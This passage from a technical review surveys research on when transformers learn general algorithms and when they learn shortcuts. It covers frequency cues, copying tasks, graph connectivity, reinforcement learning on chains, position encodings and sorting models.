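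The models gave up the frequency cue in every condition, but with little or no task data they replaced it with a strategy that was no better than guessing. In the Boolean experiments, by contrast, the network replaced the cue with the rule. Frequency still had some influence late in training, as the models were more accurate when the correct country was also the more common one.

The models might have memorised the comparisons, since the task data normally covered all pairs of countries. To test this, Chan and colleagues trained another model with 1 per cent task data and left out a random fifth (4,644) of the 23,220 pairs. The influence of true area rose about as high on the omitted pairs as on the pairs in the training data. This is good evidence that the model had learned something about each country's size and could compare countries it had never seen together. However, they ran this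 check only on the mixture with the most task data, not on the 0.1 per cent mixture in which all three phases appeared.

To test whether frequency in the data caused the first phase, the researchers evened out how often each country was mentioned, keeping the task data at 0.1 per cent. In the unaltered mixture, the most common country appeared 6,800 times as often as the rarest. Doing this in both the ordinary text and the task sentences reduced the ratio to 11. The first phase nearly disappeared, and the correct comparison emerged earlier and more strongly than in any other mixture. Comparisons of countries' GDP followed a similar pattern.

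For both country tasks, the frequency phase depended mainly on the ordinary text. When the models compared people's birth years, it depended mainly on the task sentences, perhaps because ordinary text mentions people much less often than countries. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that choosing text to even out the mentions also changes its topics, so the experiment did not vary frequency alone.

### Do the same phases appear in larger models?

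Chan and colleagues then applied the same regression to OLMo-2, a family of language models with public training data and intermediate checkpoints. They examined 26 checkpoints from each of four models, without adding any task data. In the country area task, the models' answers again followed frequency first and position later. The two smaller models stayed in the position phase, while the two larger ones moved on to the correct comparison.

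| Model | Accuracy at 17 billion tokens | Accuracy at about 1 trillion | Accuracy at last checkpoint | Correct comparison emerges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 62.9% | 45.9% | 60.9% | No |
| 7B | 68.0% | 62.3% | 64.7% | No |
| 13B | 68.2% | 68.2% | 74.4% | At about 1 trillion tokens |
| 32B | 61.5% | 79.8% | 84.5% | At about 400 billion tokens |

The 1B model's accuracy fell to about chance before partly recovering. One would expect this if the model switched from using frequency, which is somewhat informative, to using position, which is uninformative. So a falling score on such a task can reflect a change of strategy.

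The researchers also tested the 32B model on nine comparisons, including the populations of US states and the release years of films. They asked each question in both directions ("larger" and "smaller"), which gave 18 versions. At the first checkpoint, frequency was the strongest influence in 15 of them. These included eight of the nine "smaller" versions, where the more common name is usually wrong, so partial knowledge of the answers cannot easily explain the pattern. Some versions skipped a phase, but the phases that appeared mostly followed the same order.

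The first public checkpoints come after billions of tokens, when part of the frequency phase may already have passed, so Chan and colleagues reran the first 1,000 training steps of the 1B model. Frequency was the strongest influence at every measurement in seven of the nine tasks. In the other two, the true value was the strongest, with drop-one accuracies of up to 5.4 points. The researchers attribute this to noise because the model was still poor at these two tasks at the end of training. Yet they count the film release task as showing a frequency phase, although its values were only 0.6 to 2.0 points. The early phase is clear in tasks such as comparing the areas of US states, where frequency reached 21.3 points, but "seven of nine" probably makes the result look more uniform than it is.

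The small experiments predicted the order of the phases in OLMo-2 models, which are up to about 200 times larger and were trained on ordinary text alone, but not when a model would reach the correct comparison. In the small models, the timing depended on the share of task data, whereas in OLMo-2 it differed most clearly by model size. The evidence about causes comes only from the small models, since nobody changed the frequencies in OLMo-2's training data.

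## Which training data lead to the algorithm instead of the shortcut?

Zhang and colleagues weakened a cue in SimpleLogic by balancing the number of rules. But a model can also learn the true rule from data in which the cue is always right. Whether it does depends on how varied the examples are and how difficult they are for that model. Researchers have analysed this mathematically for three small tasks, and their recommendations seem to conflict. They recommend varying the inputs more for copying, leaving out the hardest inputs for a graph problem, and including enough easy inputs for reinforcement learning.

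### Varying the lengths in a copying task

In Kawata and colleagues' copying task, copying the middle token gives the right answer on every training input. They prove that a one-layer transformer can still learn to look for the earlier marker if the length of the two equal stretches of irrelevant tokens varies enough from one input to the next.

The full version of the task has several possible markers, called triggers. For each training input, a program picks a stretch length ℓ, a trigger and an answer, then fills both stretches with random tokens that are not triggers. By the paper's definition, a trained model generalises if it gives the right answer for every pair of stretch lengths, equal or not, up to a maximum input length.

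The model in the proof is much simpler than an ordinary transformer. Each token's vector contains the token's position, its identity and the identity of the previous token. An ordinary transformer needs an extra layer to add the previous token's identity to each vector, so this model starts with part of an induction head. All its weights start at zero. Training consists of one large gradient step on the matrix that produces the output, then another on the attention matrix that matches queries with keys.

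After these two steps, the attention matrix is roughly the sum of two terms:

- The positional shortcut connects the last position, T, with the middle position.
- The induction head connects a trigger with any token that comes directly after the same trigger.

Suppose a model trained only on stretches of three tokens receives `k # q d m a f c #`. The shortcut directs attention from position 9 to position 5, which holds `m`. The induction head directs it to `q`, because the token before `q` is also `#`. The model's answer depends on which term is stronger. With one trigger and one stretch length, both terms have a strength proportional to 1/T, because the untrained model spreads its attention evenly over the T tokens.

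Varying the length changes this balance. Inputs with ℓ = 3 strengthen a connection from position 9 to position 5, while inputs with ℓ = 4 strengthen a different one, from position 11 to position 6. Yet all of them strengthen the same connection between the trigger and the token after it. Let q_ℓ be the share of training inputs with stretch length ℓ. Each positional connection then has a strength of about q_ℓ/ℓ, since T grows roughly in proportion to ℓ, and the strength of the induction head is the sum over all lengths. Kawata and colleagues call the strongest positional connection divided by this sum the max-sum ratio:

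R = max(q_ℓ/ℓ) / Σ(q_ℓ/ℓ).

The table gives the ratio for three training sets in which all the lengths are equally common.

| Stretch lengths in training | Calculation | Max-sum ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 3 only | (1/3) / (1/3) | 1 |
| 1 to 4 | 1 / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) | 0.48 |
| 10 to 13 | (1/10) / (1/10 + 1/11 + 1/12 + 1/13) | 0.28 |

The ranges 1 to 4 and 10 to 13 both contain four lengths, but the ratio is much lower for 10 to 13. Inputs in that range contribute nearly equally, whereas in the range 1 to 4 the shortest inputs contribute far more than the rest, so one positional connection stands out.

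The number of triggers, N_trg, also matters. Each trigger appears in only 1/N_trg of the training inputs, so its connection to the following token is weaker by that factor. All triggers share the positional connections, which therefore keep their full strength. As a result, the threshold for the max-sum ratio is of order 1/N_trg. The trained model generalises if the ratio is below a constant times 1/N_trg, and fails on some inputs if the ratio is above a possibly larger constant times 1/N_trg. The theorem does not give the constants, so a designer cannot use it to determine whether a ratio of 0.28 is low enough for three triggers. Kawata and colleagues also prove a version for finite training sets, in which the required number of examples grows with a power of the vocabulary size.

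### The cheapest mixture of lengths

Adding more lengths lowers the ratio slowly if the range starts with very short stretches. If all lengths are equally common, a range that starts at 1 must extend to 12,367 to bring the ratio to at most 0.1, whereas a range that starts at 10 only needs to extend to 26.

Longer inputs take more computation, however, because the computation in attention grows with the square of the input length. Kawata and colleagues calculated which mixture of lengths requires the least computation per example, on average, while keeping the ratio at or below 1/N_trg. The best mixture uses lengths from 1 to N_trg, each with a probability proportional to the length.

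With four triggers, for example, 10 per cent of the inputs have stretches of length 1, 20 per cent have length 2, 30 per cent have length 3 and 40 per cent have length 4. The ratio is exactly 0.25, and the average of ℓ² is 10. Equally common lengths from 10 to 13 give a higher ratio, 0.28, and an average of 133.5. A designer can therefore gain a lot by changing how common each length is, without adding new lengths. This calculation sets the theorem's unknown constant to 1 and ignores how many examples the model needs, so the best mixture in practice may differ.

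### Does the result hold under ordinary training?

Kawata and colleagues first tested the one-layer model on stretch lengths between 3 and 15, with 8,192 training inputs. For each shortest length, accuracy on inputs with unequal stretches tended to rise as the longest length increased. With more triggers, the model needed a wider range of lengths to succeed, as the theorem predicts.

They then trained a more conventional three-layer transformer, with feed-forward layers and no built-in information about the previous token. They trained all its weights together over many steps using AdamW, a standard training algorithm. Lengths ran up to 40, and there was one trigger. Accuracy again rose as the lengths became more varied, but more gradually than in the one-layer model.

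This is good evidence that varied lengths favour the induction head under ordinary training too, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. The three-layer experiment used only one trigger, so it could not test how the threshold depends on the number of triggers. The researchers also stopped training once accuracy on new in-distribution inputs exceeded 90 per cent. Networks sometimes stop using a shortcut later in training, so longer runs might have produced a different boundary. The test inputs had the same total lengths as the training inputs and differed only in the position of the first trigger, whereas the theorem covers all lengths up to the maximum.

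### When the shortcut predicts better than the general method

In the copying task, the shortcut and the rule are equally accurate on the training data. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, studied a case where the shortcut is more accurate. They used Markov chains, random processes in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. They drew K ten-state chains, kept them fixed, and trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next state in sequences from these chains.

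The model can predict well in two ways. It can count which states followed the current one earlier in the sequence, which works for any chain. It can also identify which of the K chains produced the sequence and use the probabilities it learned for that chain. Gibson and colleagues call this second method memorising, but it fits the definition of a shortcut because it works on new sequences from the K chains and fails on sequences from other chains. It also needs a shorter sequence than counting does to predict well, because the model has already learned the probabilities and only has to identify the chain.

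What the model learned depended on the number of chains and on the length of training.

| Number of chains in training | Behaviour during training |
|---|---|
| Below a lower threshold, K₁* | Learns to recall the training chains and does not generalise |
| Between K₁* and a higher threshold, K₂* | Learns the general counting method abruptly, then replaces it with recall |
| Above K₂* | Learns the general counting method and keeps it |

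Gibson and colleagues attribute the lower threshold to a race between the two mechanisms. Above this threshold, the general method appeared after about the same number of training steps, regardless of the number of chains. The higher threshold depends on storage. Their evidence suggests that the network can no longer reliably encode and retrieve the chains when there are more than K₂* of them.

Between the thresholds, the general method lasted for a time roughly proportional to 1/(K₂* − K)², so halving the distance to K₂* made it last about four times as long. A model tested during that period would generalise well but lose that ability with further training. The storage limit also suggests that a training set varied enough for a small network may not be varied enough for a larger one trained for a long time.

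### Graphs that are too hard for the network

More varied training data can do harm when it adds inputs that the network cannot solve. In *When Do Transformers Learn Heuristics for Graph Connectivity?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to decide whether a path connects each pair of nodes in a graph. Each training graph had 20 nodes, and each possible edge had an 8 per cent chance of being present. A two-layer transformer trained on a billion such graphs, each used only once.

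The researchers counted a graph as correct only if the model classified every pair of nodes correctly. The model was almost perfect on new random graphs, but its accuracy fell to nearly zero on graphs made of two separate ten-node chains and on graphs made of two separate ten-node cliques (groups in which every node has an edge to every other). Trying many training settings and adding layers did not solve the problem.

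Ye and colleagues show that two layers are enough to follow a chain of ten nodes. They use the adjacency matrix A, a table with a 1 for every pair of nodes that share an edge and for every node paired with itself. In the matrix power A^k, the entry for two nodes is positive exactly when a path of at most k edges connects them. An attention layer can multiply three copies of the matrix it receives, so the first layer can turn A into A³ and the second can turn A³ into A⁹. A network with L layers can therefore connect nodes up to 3^L edges apart. For two layers the limit is nine edges, which is the distance between the ends of a ten-node chain.

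Ye and colleagues also prove that the network cannot do better than this. Define the diameter of a graph as the greatest distance between any two connected nodes. For every L-layer network of the kind they analyse, some graph with a diameter above 3^L makes it fail. The proof considers two cases:

- If some layer ever links two unconnected nodes, the researchers can build a graph that preserves this mistake and also contains a path longer than 3^L.
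- If no layer ever does so, each layer can at most triple the distance over which information has spread, so the network misses connected pairs that are more than 3^L edges apart.

The theorem applies to a "disentangled" transformer, which appends each layer's output to the vectors instead of adding it to them. It also assumes that no weight is negative, but the limit still held in trained models whose weights could be negative. Two-layer networks were more than 99 per cent accurate on connected pairs up to 9 edges apart, and three-layer networks on pairs up to 27 edges apart. Both were unreliable beyond that. A standard two-layer transformer also had a limit of 9.

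### How unsolvable graphs strengthen a heuristic

The two-layer network could have solved the chains, so something in training must have led it to another method. To find out what, Ye and colleagues split each layer's attention weights into two parts, which they call channels. This split is possible if the network treats all nodes alike, as the trained networks approximately did.

The algorithmic channel passes information only along edges and computes the matrix powers. The heuristic channel ignores which nodes are joined to which and uses totals, mainly each node's degree (its number of edges). Degree is a useful cue in random graphs, and the model in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* relied on it too. But in a graph of two equal cliques, every node has the same high degree and no path connects the two cliques, so the model cannot use degree to tell which pairs are connected. The same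 is true of two equal chains, where the degrees are low but identical in both.

Strengthening the heuristic channel raises the scores of node pairs whether or not they are connected. Let D be the amount by which a small increase raises a pair's score, and let p be the probability of a connection that the model currently predicts. The effect on the loss is then proportional to

Σ(unconnected pairs) D − Σ(connected pairs) D·(1 − p)/p.

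Training weakens the channel if the result is positive and strengthens it if the result is negative. A connected pair to which the model already assigns a probability of 0.9 has a weight of only 0.11 in the second sum. A connected pair with a probability of 0.01 has a weight of 99, so it can offset the penalty from 99 unconnected pairs whose scores rise by the same amount.

Graphs beyond the limit are harmful because the algorithmic channel cannot reach pairs more than 3^L edges apart, so p stays close to zero for these pairs unless the heuristic channel raises it. If the whole graph is connected, it has no unconnected pairs to penalise the heuristic, so training on it can only strengthen the heuristic.

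By contrast, graphs within the limit eventually weaken the heuristic. Both channels grow at first, because the model has not yet learned even the easy pairs. The algorithmic channel then learns to recognise the connected pairs, and their weight in the second sum shrinks towards zero, while disconnected graphs continue to penalise the heuristic for linking separate components.

The theorem guarantees that the heuristic disappears if these penalties outweigh the rewards at the point where training settles. Whether they do depends on the state of the trained network as well as the data. Removing the unsolvable graphs makes the condition easier to satisfy, but the theorem does not prove that removing them is always enough.

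### Training only on graphs within the limit

Ye and colleagues tested the prediction on a one-layer disentangled transformer, whose limit is a diameter of 3. They trained it on random eight-node graphs, varying the maximum diameter, and tested it on graphs containing two chains, at two chain lengths.

| Largest diameter in training | Result on the two-chain graphs |
|---|---|
| 2 (below the limit) | Solved the shorter chains but failed on the longer ones |
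| 3 (at the limit) | Worked on both lengths |
| 4 (above the limit) | Struggled on both lengths |

When the training graphs had a diameter of at most 3, the algorithmic channel's share of the weights rose to nearly 100 per cent. Even when a small proportion of the training graphs exceeded this limit, the network still made perfect predictions on the two-chain graphs as long as the algorithmic channel's share was above roughly 90 per cent.

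The result for a largest diameter of 2 shows that it is possible to remove too many hard graphs. The network also needs training graphs with the largest diameter it can handle, otherwise it does not learn to connect nodes that far apart. This may explain why adding layers did not help in the first experiment. A three-layer network can connect nodes up to 27 edges apart, but a graph with 20 nodes cannot have a diameter above 19, so the training data contained no graphs at the network's limit.

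The same restriction helped standard transformers. Ye and colleagues retrained the two-layer model on random graphs with 20 nodes, excluding those with a diameter above 9. It then generalised to two chains of up to ten nodes each and did better on the two cliques. This strongly supports the explanation, because only the choice of training graphs changed. However, the longest distance in the chain test was 9, which the training graphs could also contain. The test therefore showed that the model could handle graphs of a new shape, but not whether it could handle greater distances.

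### Easy examples in reinforcement learning

In the copying and connectivity tasks, the training data give the correct output for every input. Outcome-based reinforcement learning gives the model less information. The model writes its own intermediate steps, and its reward depends only on whether its final answer is right. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies which training examples make this kind of training work.

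Their main task also uses a graph with two separate chains of n nodes each, but the edges are directed. The input lists the edges of both chains, followed by a starting node. The model writes one node at a time and stops when it writes the last node of either chain. The reward is 1 if that node is in the same chain as the starting node, and 0 otherwise.

Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve this task for all chain lengths by answering immediately. A single layer is enough if the model can write intermediate steps. Following the edges forward solves the task efficiently, but a model could also move back and forth along the correct chain many times before reaching its end. Both methods can earn almost the full reward because the reward does not depend on the number of steps.

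Ran-Milo and colleagues measure how easy the data are by their "simplicity mass". For a distance s, this is the probability that a training example starts at most s steps from the end of its chain. They prove two results about a one-layer transformer without softmax, the function that normally turns attention scores into weights that sum to one:

- If a fixed share of the examples start within a constant distance of the end, the model learns to step forward with a probability as close to 1 as desired. The training time grows with n², and the model can then start anywhere in the chain.
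- If every example starts more than a fixed fraction of the chain's length from the end, the model's behaviour stays almost the same as before training, for a time that grows exponentially with n.

Training on hard examples fails because the untrained model almost never follows a long chain without jumping to an unrelated node. Suppose it has a 10 per cent chance of such a jump at each step and otherwise moves forward. After a jump, it is about equally likely to reach either end. From three steps away, the model avoids a jump 73 per cent of the time and earns an average reward of 0.86. From 100 steps away, it almost always jumps at least once, so its average reward is about 0.5, the same as for guessing.

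If a small change in the weights reduces the chance of a jump from 10 to 9 per cent, the average reward rises by 0.012 for starting points three steps away, but by less than 0.00003 for those 100 steps away. Training on the distant starting points therefore provides almost no signal in favour of the change. Once the model has learned to step forward from the easy examples, it can do so everywhere in the chain, because it treats all nodes alike.

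The proof assumes that only the attention matrix changes during training and that the gradients are exact instead of estimated from samples. It also assumes that the untrained model already moves forward somewhat more often than backward and has some chance of switching chains. The positive result also requires that the training data contain no examples of intermediate difficulty, though experiments suggest that this condition is unnecessary.

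### From chains to language models

In experiments on the chain task, Ran-Milo and colleagues dropped most of these assumptions. They trained both matrices of the one-layer model from small random values, using sampled outputs. When every starting position was equally common, the model solved at least 99.3 per cent of the test examples for chains of 4, 8 and 12 nodes. It also learned the efficient method, going straight to the end in 94.2 per cent of cases even on the longest chains.

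A model trained on 12-node chains with starting points at most four steps from the end solved every test example up to 11 steps from the end, always by the direct route. Training on these easy examples alone was enough for this task and gave slightly better results than training on all distances.

The researchers then trained two small language models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with reinforcement learning. Each problem was a shuffled list of equations with 15 variables, and the model had to find the value of one variable. A problem's difficulty was the length of its longest chain of dependencies. All the tests used problems of the highest difficulty.

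They ran a similar experiment on a model with 100 million parameters that had already learned from worked solutions to easier arithmetic problems. For this model, they counted a problem as solved if at least one of 128 attempts was correct.

| Model | Trained on the hardest problems only | Trained on a mixture that included the hardest | Trained on a mixture without the hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
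| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 52.9% | 96.2% | 91.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 50.2% | 99.3% | 98.6% |
| 100-million-parameter model (128 attempts) | 43.2% | 84.8% | 78.7% |

The answers for Qwen and Llama were always 0 or 1, so training on the hardest problems alone left both models close to guessing. Mixtures without the hardest problems worked far better, even though the test problems were harder than any in their training data. Longer training would probably not have helped the models that saw only the hardest problems, because their progress had levelled off.

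A mixture is also more varied than a set of equally hard problems, so variety could have caused the improvement. To check this, Ran-Milo and colleagues compared mixtures with the same number of difficulty levels and the same share of the hardest problems. Qwen scored 96.8 per cent after training on levels 5, 10 and 15, but 52.9 per cent after training on levels 13, 14 and 15. The 100-million-parameter model scored 80.2 per cent after training on levels 10, 13, 17 and 20, but 48.2 per cent after training on levels 17 to 20. This is convincing evidence that the easy problems themselves caused the improvement.

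Training only on very simple problems produced a model that could solve the hardest ones in the chain task, but not in the equation task. One plausible reason is that the chain task repeats the same step until the end, while the equations can branch, so the model must also learn to keep track of several intermediate results. Ran-Milo and colleagues do not establish what minimum mixture of problems the equation task needs.

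### Why the recommendations do not conflict

A longer or larger input creates a different problem in each of the three tasks.

| Task | Recommended training data | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Copying after a trigger | Many stretch lengths, with the longer ones more common | One positional connection becomes stronger than the induction head |
| Graph connectivity | Graphs up to the network's limit, with few or none beyond it | Distant pairs strengthen degree counting |
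| Chains with reinforcement learning | Enough examples that start near the end | The reward gives the model almost no information |

In the copying task, attention can find the earlier trigger in one step, however far back it is. Longer stretches therefore do not make the rule harder to apply, and the designer can vary their length freely to weaken the positional shortcut. In the connectivity task, a larger diameter requires more computation, and the network has too few layers for diameters beyond 3^L. In reinforcement learning on chains, the model can write as many steps as it needs, so a long chain is solvable in principle, but the untrained model succeeds on it too rarely to learn from it.

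Applying a recommendation to the wrong task could therefore make a shortcut more likely. Varying the diameters of the graphs as widely as possible would produce many graphs that exceed the network's limit, and these would strengthen the heuristic. Restricting the copying task to a single short length to keep it easy would raise the max-sum ratio to 1, its worst possible value.

The effect of unsuitable data also differs by task. On copying and connectivity, the model learns a shortcut that gives the right answer on many or all of the training inputs. On the chains, a model trained only on distant starting points learns no shortcut and hardly changes. An in-distribution test would reveal this failure immediately but would miss the positional shortcut.

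The advice on hard examples is the most difficult to reconcile. The connectivity network needed training graphs at the limit of its ability, while the chain model needed no hard examples, probably because it uses the same weights for every step it writes, so learning to step forward near the end is enough for the whole chain. The connectivity network must answer in a single pass, and graphs with small diameters do not require its full reach. Saparov and colleagues' search model, which also had to answer directly, likewise needed enough training problems with a long lookahead.

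Difficulty also depends on what a model can already do. For the 100-million-parameter model, the "easy" problems in the reinforcement learning mixture required ten arithmetic operations, because it had already learned to solve problems up to that size. These problems might be too hard for a model that had not. For connectivity, adding one layer triples the largest diameter that counts as solvable, so a training set that suits a two-layer network may lack the hardest examples a three-layer network needs.

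A designer can calculate the limit for connectivity because Ye and colleagues proved a formula for it. Most tasks have no such formula, but measurements can partly replace it. For reinforcement learning, the designer can check how often the untrained model succeeds at each level of difficulty and include levels where it does better than guessing. For direct answers, the designer can measure a trained model's accuracy at each level, as Ye and colleagues did for each distance between nodes. A sharp drop may mean that the network has reached its limit or that the training data contained too few examples at that level. The designer would have to add more examples and train again to find out which.

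## Do position encodings, attention and feed-forward layers change what is learned?

Training data alone do not determine what a model learns, since the sorting models of Gatmiry and colleagues learned different methods from the same lists. The network's design could also matter, by making either the rule or the shortcut easier to represent or learn. Researchers have changed each main component of the transformer and compared the results. Most measured accuracy on longer or otherwise unfamiliar inputs, and few varied a bias in the training data.

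### What each position encoding makes easy

In Kawata and colleagues' copying task, a model using the positional shortcut has to locate the middle token from the last one, such as position 5 from position 9 in `k d m # q a f c #`. The common position encodings let it do this in different ways.

An absolute encoding gives every position its own vector, so the network can learn a direct link between position 9 and position 5. Rotary encoding (RoPE), which most current language models use, represents distances instead. It rotates the query at position t by an angle tβ and the key at position u by uβ, where β is a fixed frequency, so their positions affect how well they match only through (t − u)β. RoPE uses many frequencies at once, which helps the network tell distances apart. With RoPE, the shortcut linking position 9 to position 5 becomes "look back four positions".

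A simpler scheme called ALiBi lowers each attention score by an amount that grows with distance, which favours recent tokens. Decoder-only transformers can work without any position encoding, because their mask gives them some information about order. If an attention head spreads its weight evenly over t visible tokens, a distinctive first token receives a weight of 1/t, which the network can use to compute the current token's position.

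None of these choices rules out the positional shortcut. Varying the stretch lengths should weaken it under rotary encoding too, because stretches of four tokens require the model to look back five positions instead of four.

*A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) predicts from the position encoding and the task alone whether a model can use position to generalise to longer inputs. Finding the previous token always means looking back one step, which a rotary encoding can represent at any length. Copying a whole string means looking back by an amount that grows with the string, so no fixed distance works. The theory scores the first combination 1 and the second 0. Across 2,625 measurements on trained models, the score cleanly separated the combinations that generalised from those that did not. On an induction task, the model generalised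 despite a positional score of 0 because it could find the right token by its content.

Longer inputs contain both new positions and new distances between tokens. To separate the two, Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, kept the input length at 256 tokens and varied only how far back the model had to copy from. They trained eight-layer decoder-only transformers to copy ten random numbers after a delay of 15 to 25 tokens. Models with rotary encoding, ALiBi or no position encoding were all accurate within that range. Outside it, models with no encoding did best and those with rotary encoding did worst.

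The same researchers also widened the range of training delays in steps, from 0–5 up to 0–50. Wider ranges let the models copy over more unfamiliar distances, but the gain grew more slowly than the range. Widening the range changes how varied the data is, as in Kawata and colleagues' experiments, but it does not vary a cue that competes with the rule.

In one experiment, models learned plain copying at delays of 15 to 25 together with a second task, copying only the even numbers, at delays of 45 to 55. Models with ALiBi or no encoding became less accurate at plain copying, even at the delays used to train it, but rotary models did not.

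### Copying when position is the rule

In Kawata and colleagues' task, the rule is to match content and the shortcut is to use position. Copying a whole string reverses these roles. The rule is positional, since the kth output token must equal the kth input token. The shortcut is to take the last few tokens written, find the same sequence in the input and copy what follows it.

This shortcut fails when a sequence occurs more than once. In the string `0 1 1 0 1 0`, for example, `0 1` is followed first by `1` and later by `0`. After a model writes `0 1`, these two tokens alone don't determine which token it should copy next.

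Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, trained transformers from scratch to copy strings of two symbols, with lengths from 1 to 100. They used a small model with one layer and a larger one with 12, and compared rotary encoding, ALiBi, no encoding and a hybrid of rotary and none. They repeated each setting with eight random seeds. They also used two kinds of training string:

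- In uniform strings, both symbols are equally likely at every position.
- In imbalanced strings, the program first picks the probability of one symbol from seven values between 0.05 and 0.95, then draws the whole string with that probability.

The imbalanced strings make the shortcut much less reliable. In a uniform string, two separate stretches of 20 symbols match by chance about once in a million times. If one symbol has probability 0.95, two symbols match with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so two stretches of 20 match about 14 per cent of the time. Using imbalanced strings therefore has much the same effect as lowering the bias strength of a cue, although Wen and colleagues do not describe it that way or measure how often the shortcut is right.

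Models trained on uniform strings copied new uniform strings perfectly but did poorly on other kinds. Models trained for long enough on imbalanced strings were almost perfect on every kind tested, including strings built by repeatedly joining a string to a copy of itself with a random symbol in between. This is what one would expect if uniform data had led the models to rely on matching. Changing the training strings had a large effect on accuracy within the training lengths, but the models failed on longer strings with all four position encodings.

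The researchers examined attention in a small two-layer network to see what a rotary model had learned from imbalanced data, using a string of length 100 that the network copied wrongly. In the first layer, some attention went to the fixed marker tokens around the string, which could help the model track its position. The rest went to tokens a fixed distance away, which is typical of matching recent context. The final layer attended to the correct input token and also to wrong tokens nearby, at regular intervals. On strings longer than those in training, attention to the markers broke down once the copied position passed the training range.

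Wen and colleagues conclude that the model combines context matching with a positional method tied to the training lengths. The maps fit that description well, but they do not show how much each pattern contributed, because the researchers did not remove either one to see how the answers changed.

A lack of capacity does not explain the failures of the deeper models either. The researchers prove that no one-layer transformer can copy all binary strings of up to five symbols if its position encoding depends only on distance, which includes rotary encoding, ALiBi and no encoding. Two layers with rotary encoding can copy all strings up to a maximum length that depends on how large the weights may be. A correct positional method therefore exists for the deeper networks, but training did not find one that also worked on longer strings.

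### An encoding built for copying

Wen and colleagues then designed an encoding that makes the positional rule simple. It gives every token a row and a column, and each line break starts a new row. If the input string is on one line and the copy on the next, the distance between a token's column and its copy's column stays the same however long the string is. Rotary encoding can represent a fixed distance easily, so one attention layer is enough.

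After training on strings of up to 100 symbols, a one-layer model with this two-dimensional encoding perfectly copied strings more than 1,000 times that length. When the researchers replaced the line break with another separator, the encoding could no longer detect the rows and most of the benefit disappeared. This is good evidence that aligning the columns caused the improvement.

The difference also appeared in language models with 1.4 billion parameters. The researchers first trained them on ordinary text and then on imbalanced strings of up to about 1,000 tokens. The table gives the percentage of strings the models copied exactly.

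| String length | Rotary encoding | Two-dimensional rotary encoding |
|---|---|---|
| 1K | 99.6 | 100 |
| 2K | 26.8 | 100 |
| 4K | 0 | 92.0 |
| 8K | 0 | 61.8 |

The two models had similar average scores on common-sense questions (45.9 and 46.8 per cent). Still, an encoding that makes tokens easier to retrieve by position could strengthen a positional shortcut in tasks where the rule depends on content. The copying experiments do not test this, because relying on position is always correct in them.

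### Attention based only on position

An earlier design relied much more on position. In *Positional Attention*, Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and colleagues (2024) computed queries and keys from the position encodings alone, so the tokens supplied the values that attention moved around but could not influence where the network attended. The idea came from parallel computing, where many algorithms fix in advance which processors exchange data, whatever the data are.

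Positional attention suits tests with numbers from a new range. In an ordinary transformer, unfamiliar numbers can change both the attention weights and the content that attention moves. With positional attention, the weights stay the same, and only the later steps must handle the new numbers. Back de Luca and colleagues found that their models did better than standard transformers on unfamiliar inputs when the underlying algorithm relied only on position. Both kinds of model did poorly on induction-head tasks, where the position of the answer depends on the tokens.

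Their proofs suggest that the problem is not a basic lack of expressive power. Positional attention can simulate a general model of parallel computing in which N machines exchange data over R rounds, although it needs about 2R·log₂ N layers. The researchers suspect that the restriction makes good weights harder to find in training when the task needs attention to depend on content. They compared architectures and did not vary a cue, so their results are not direct evidence about shortcuts. By construction, though, positional attention cannot select a token by its identity, but it can still attend to the middle position.

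*Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) changes how sharply attention focuses, using a temperature that sets how steeply the weight falls from the best candidate to the others. Its modified attention layer still gave correct answers at a thousand times its training size on a task where ordinary attention fails. This experiment, too, tests length generalisation with no competing cue.

### Two ways to sort a list

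The most detailed evidence on attention layers comes from Gatmiry and colleagues, who studied two-layer sorting models with one attention head per layer and no position encoding. At each step, a model had to find the next larger number in the input, a task for which one layer is enough. Not all of the models needed their second attention layer.

Without the second attention layer, accuracy in sorting whole lists of 16 numbers almost always either stayed at 100 per cent or fell to about zero. Removing the first attention layer always reduced it to zero. Gatmiry and colleagues call models that don't need the second attention layer single-stage and the others two-stage. Only the two-stage models still sorted well as the lists grew longer.

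The reason is that the gaps between neighbouring numbers shrink as lists get longer. If K different numbers come from the range 1 to N, the average gap in the sorted list is (N + 1)/(K + 1). With N = 256, it is about 15 for a list of 16, about 4 for a list of 64 and exactly 1 for a list of 256. Gaps of 1 are therefore uncommon in training but unavoidable in the longest lists.

Single-stage models attend to several numbers a little larger than the current one, and the later steps seem to pick the right one among them. About 3.6 numbers received noticeable attention at each step at the training length, and 8.7 did in lists eight times as long. In the first layer of two-stage models, the figures were about 1.5 and 3.1, so that layer had fewer candidates to separate.

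In two-stage models, the first layer mostly handles small gaps and the second mostly handles large ones. When the researchers removed the second attention layer, most two-stage models still found the next number every time if the gap was 1. In a separate experiment, the researchers forced one layer at a time to attend to a chosen number. At gaps of 20 or more, redirecting the second layer nearly always changed the output to that number, while redirecting the first layer's direct contribution had almost no effect.

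At medium gaps, the first layer seems to provide a hint for the second. When Gatmiry and colleagues forced the first layer to attend to a particular number, the second usually attended to something between the current number and that one. The hint acts as an upper limit, so the second layer has to search only a small part of the list. This is stronger evidence than attention maps alone because it measures the effect of changing the attention. However, the division of work between the layers varied between seeds, and the researchers present the hint as only a partial explanation of why two-stage models handle longer lists.

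They also varied the length of the training lists, which changes how common small gaps are. Single-stage models sorted runs of consecutive numbers perfectly when trained on lists of 64 numbers. But longer lists contain fewer large gaps, and models trained on them failed at smaller gap sizes than models trained on short lists did. Two-stage models trained on lists of fewer than 16 numbers did not generalise perfectly to the longest lists. Using both layers therefore helped only if the training data contained enough of the relevant gaps.

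### How initial weights select the method

The program draws the weights at random before training, and the initial scale σ sets their typical size. With σ = 0.01 in both layers and numbers up to 128, 26 of 100 models became two-stage. Small changes to one layer were enough to decide whether a model became two-stage.

| Initial scale of layer 1 | Initial scale of layer 2 | Two-stage models |
|---|---|---|
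| 0.01 | 0.01 | 26% |
| 0.01 | 0.013 | 100% |
| 0.012 | 0.01 | 0% |

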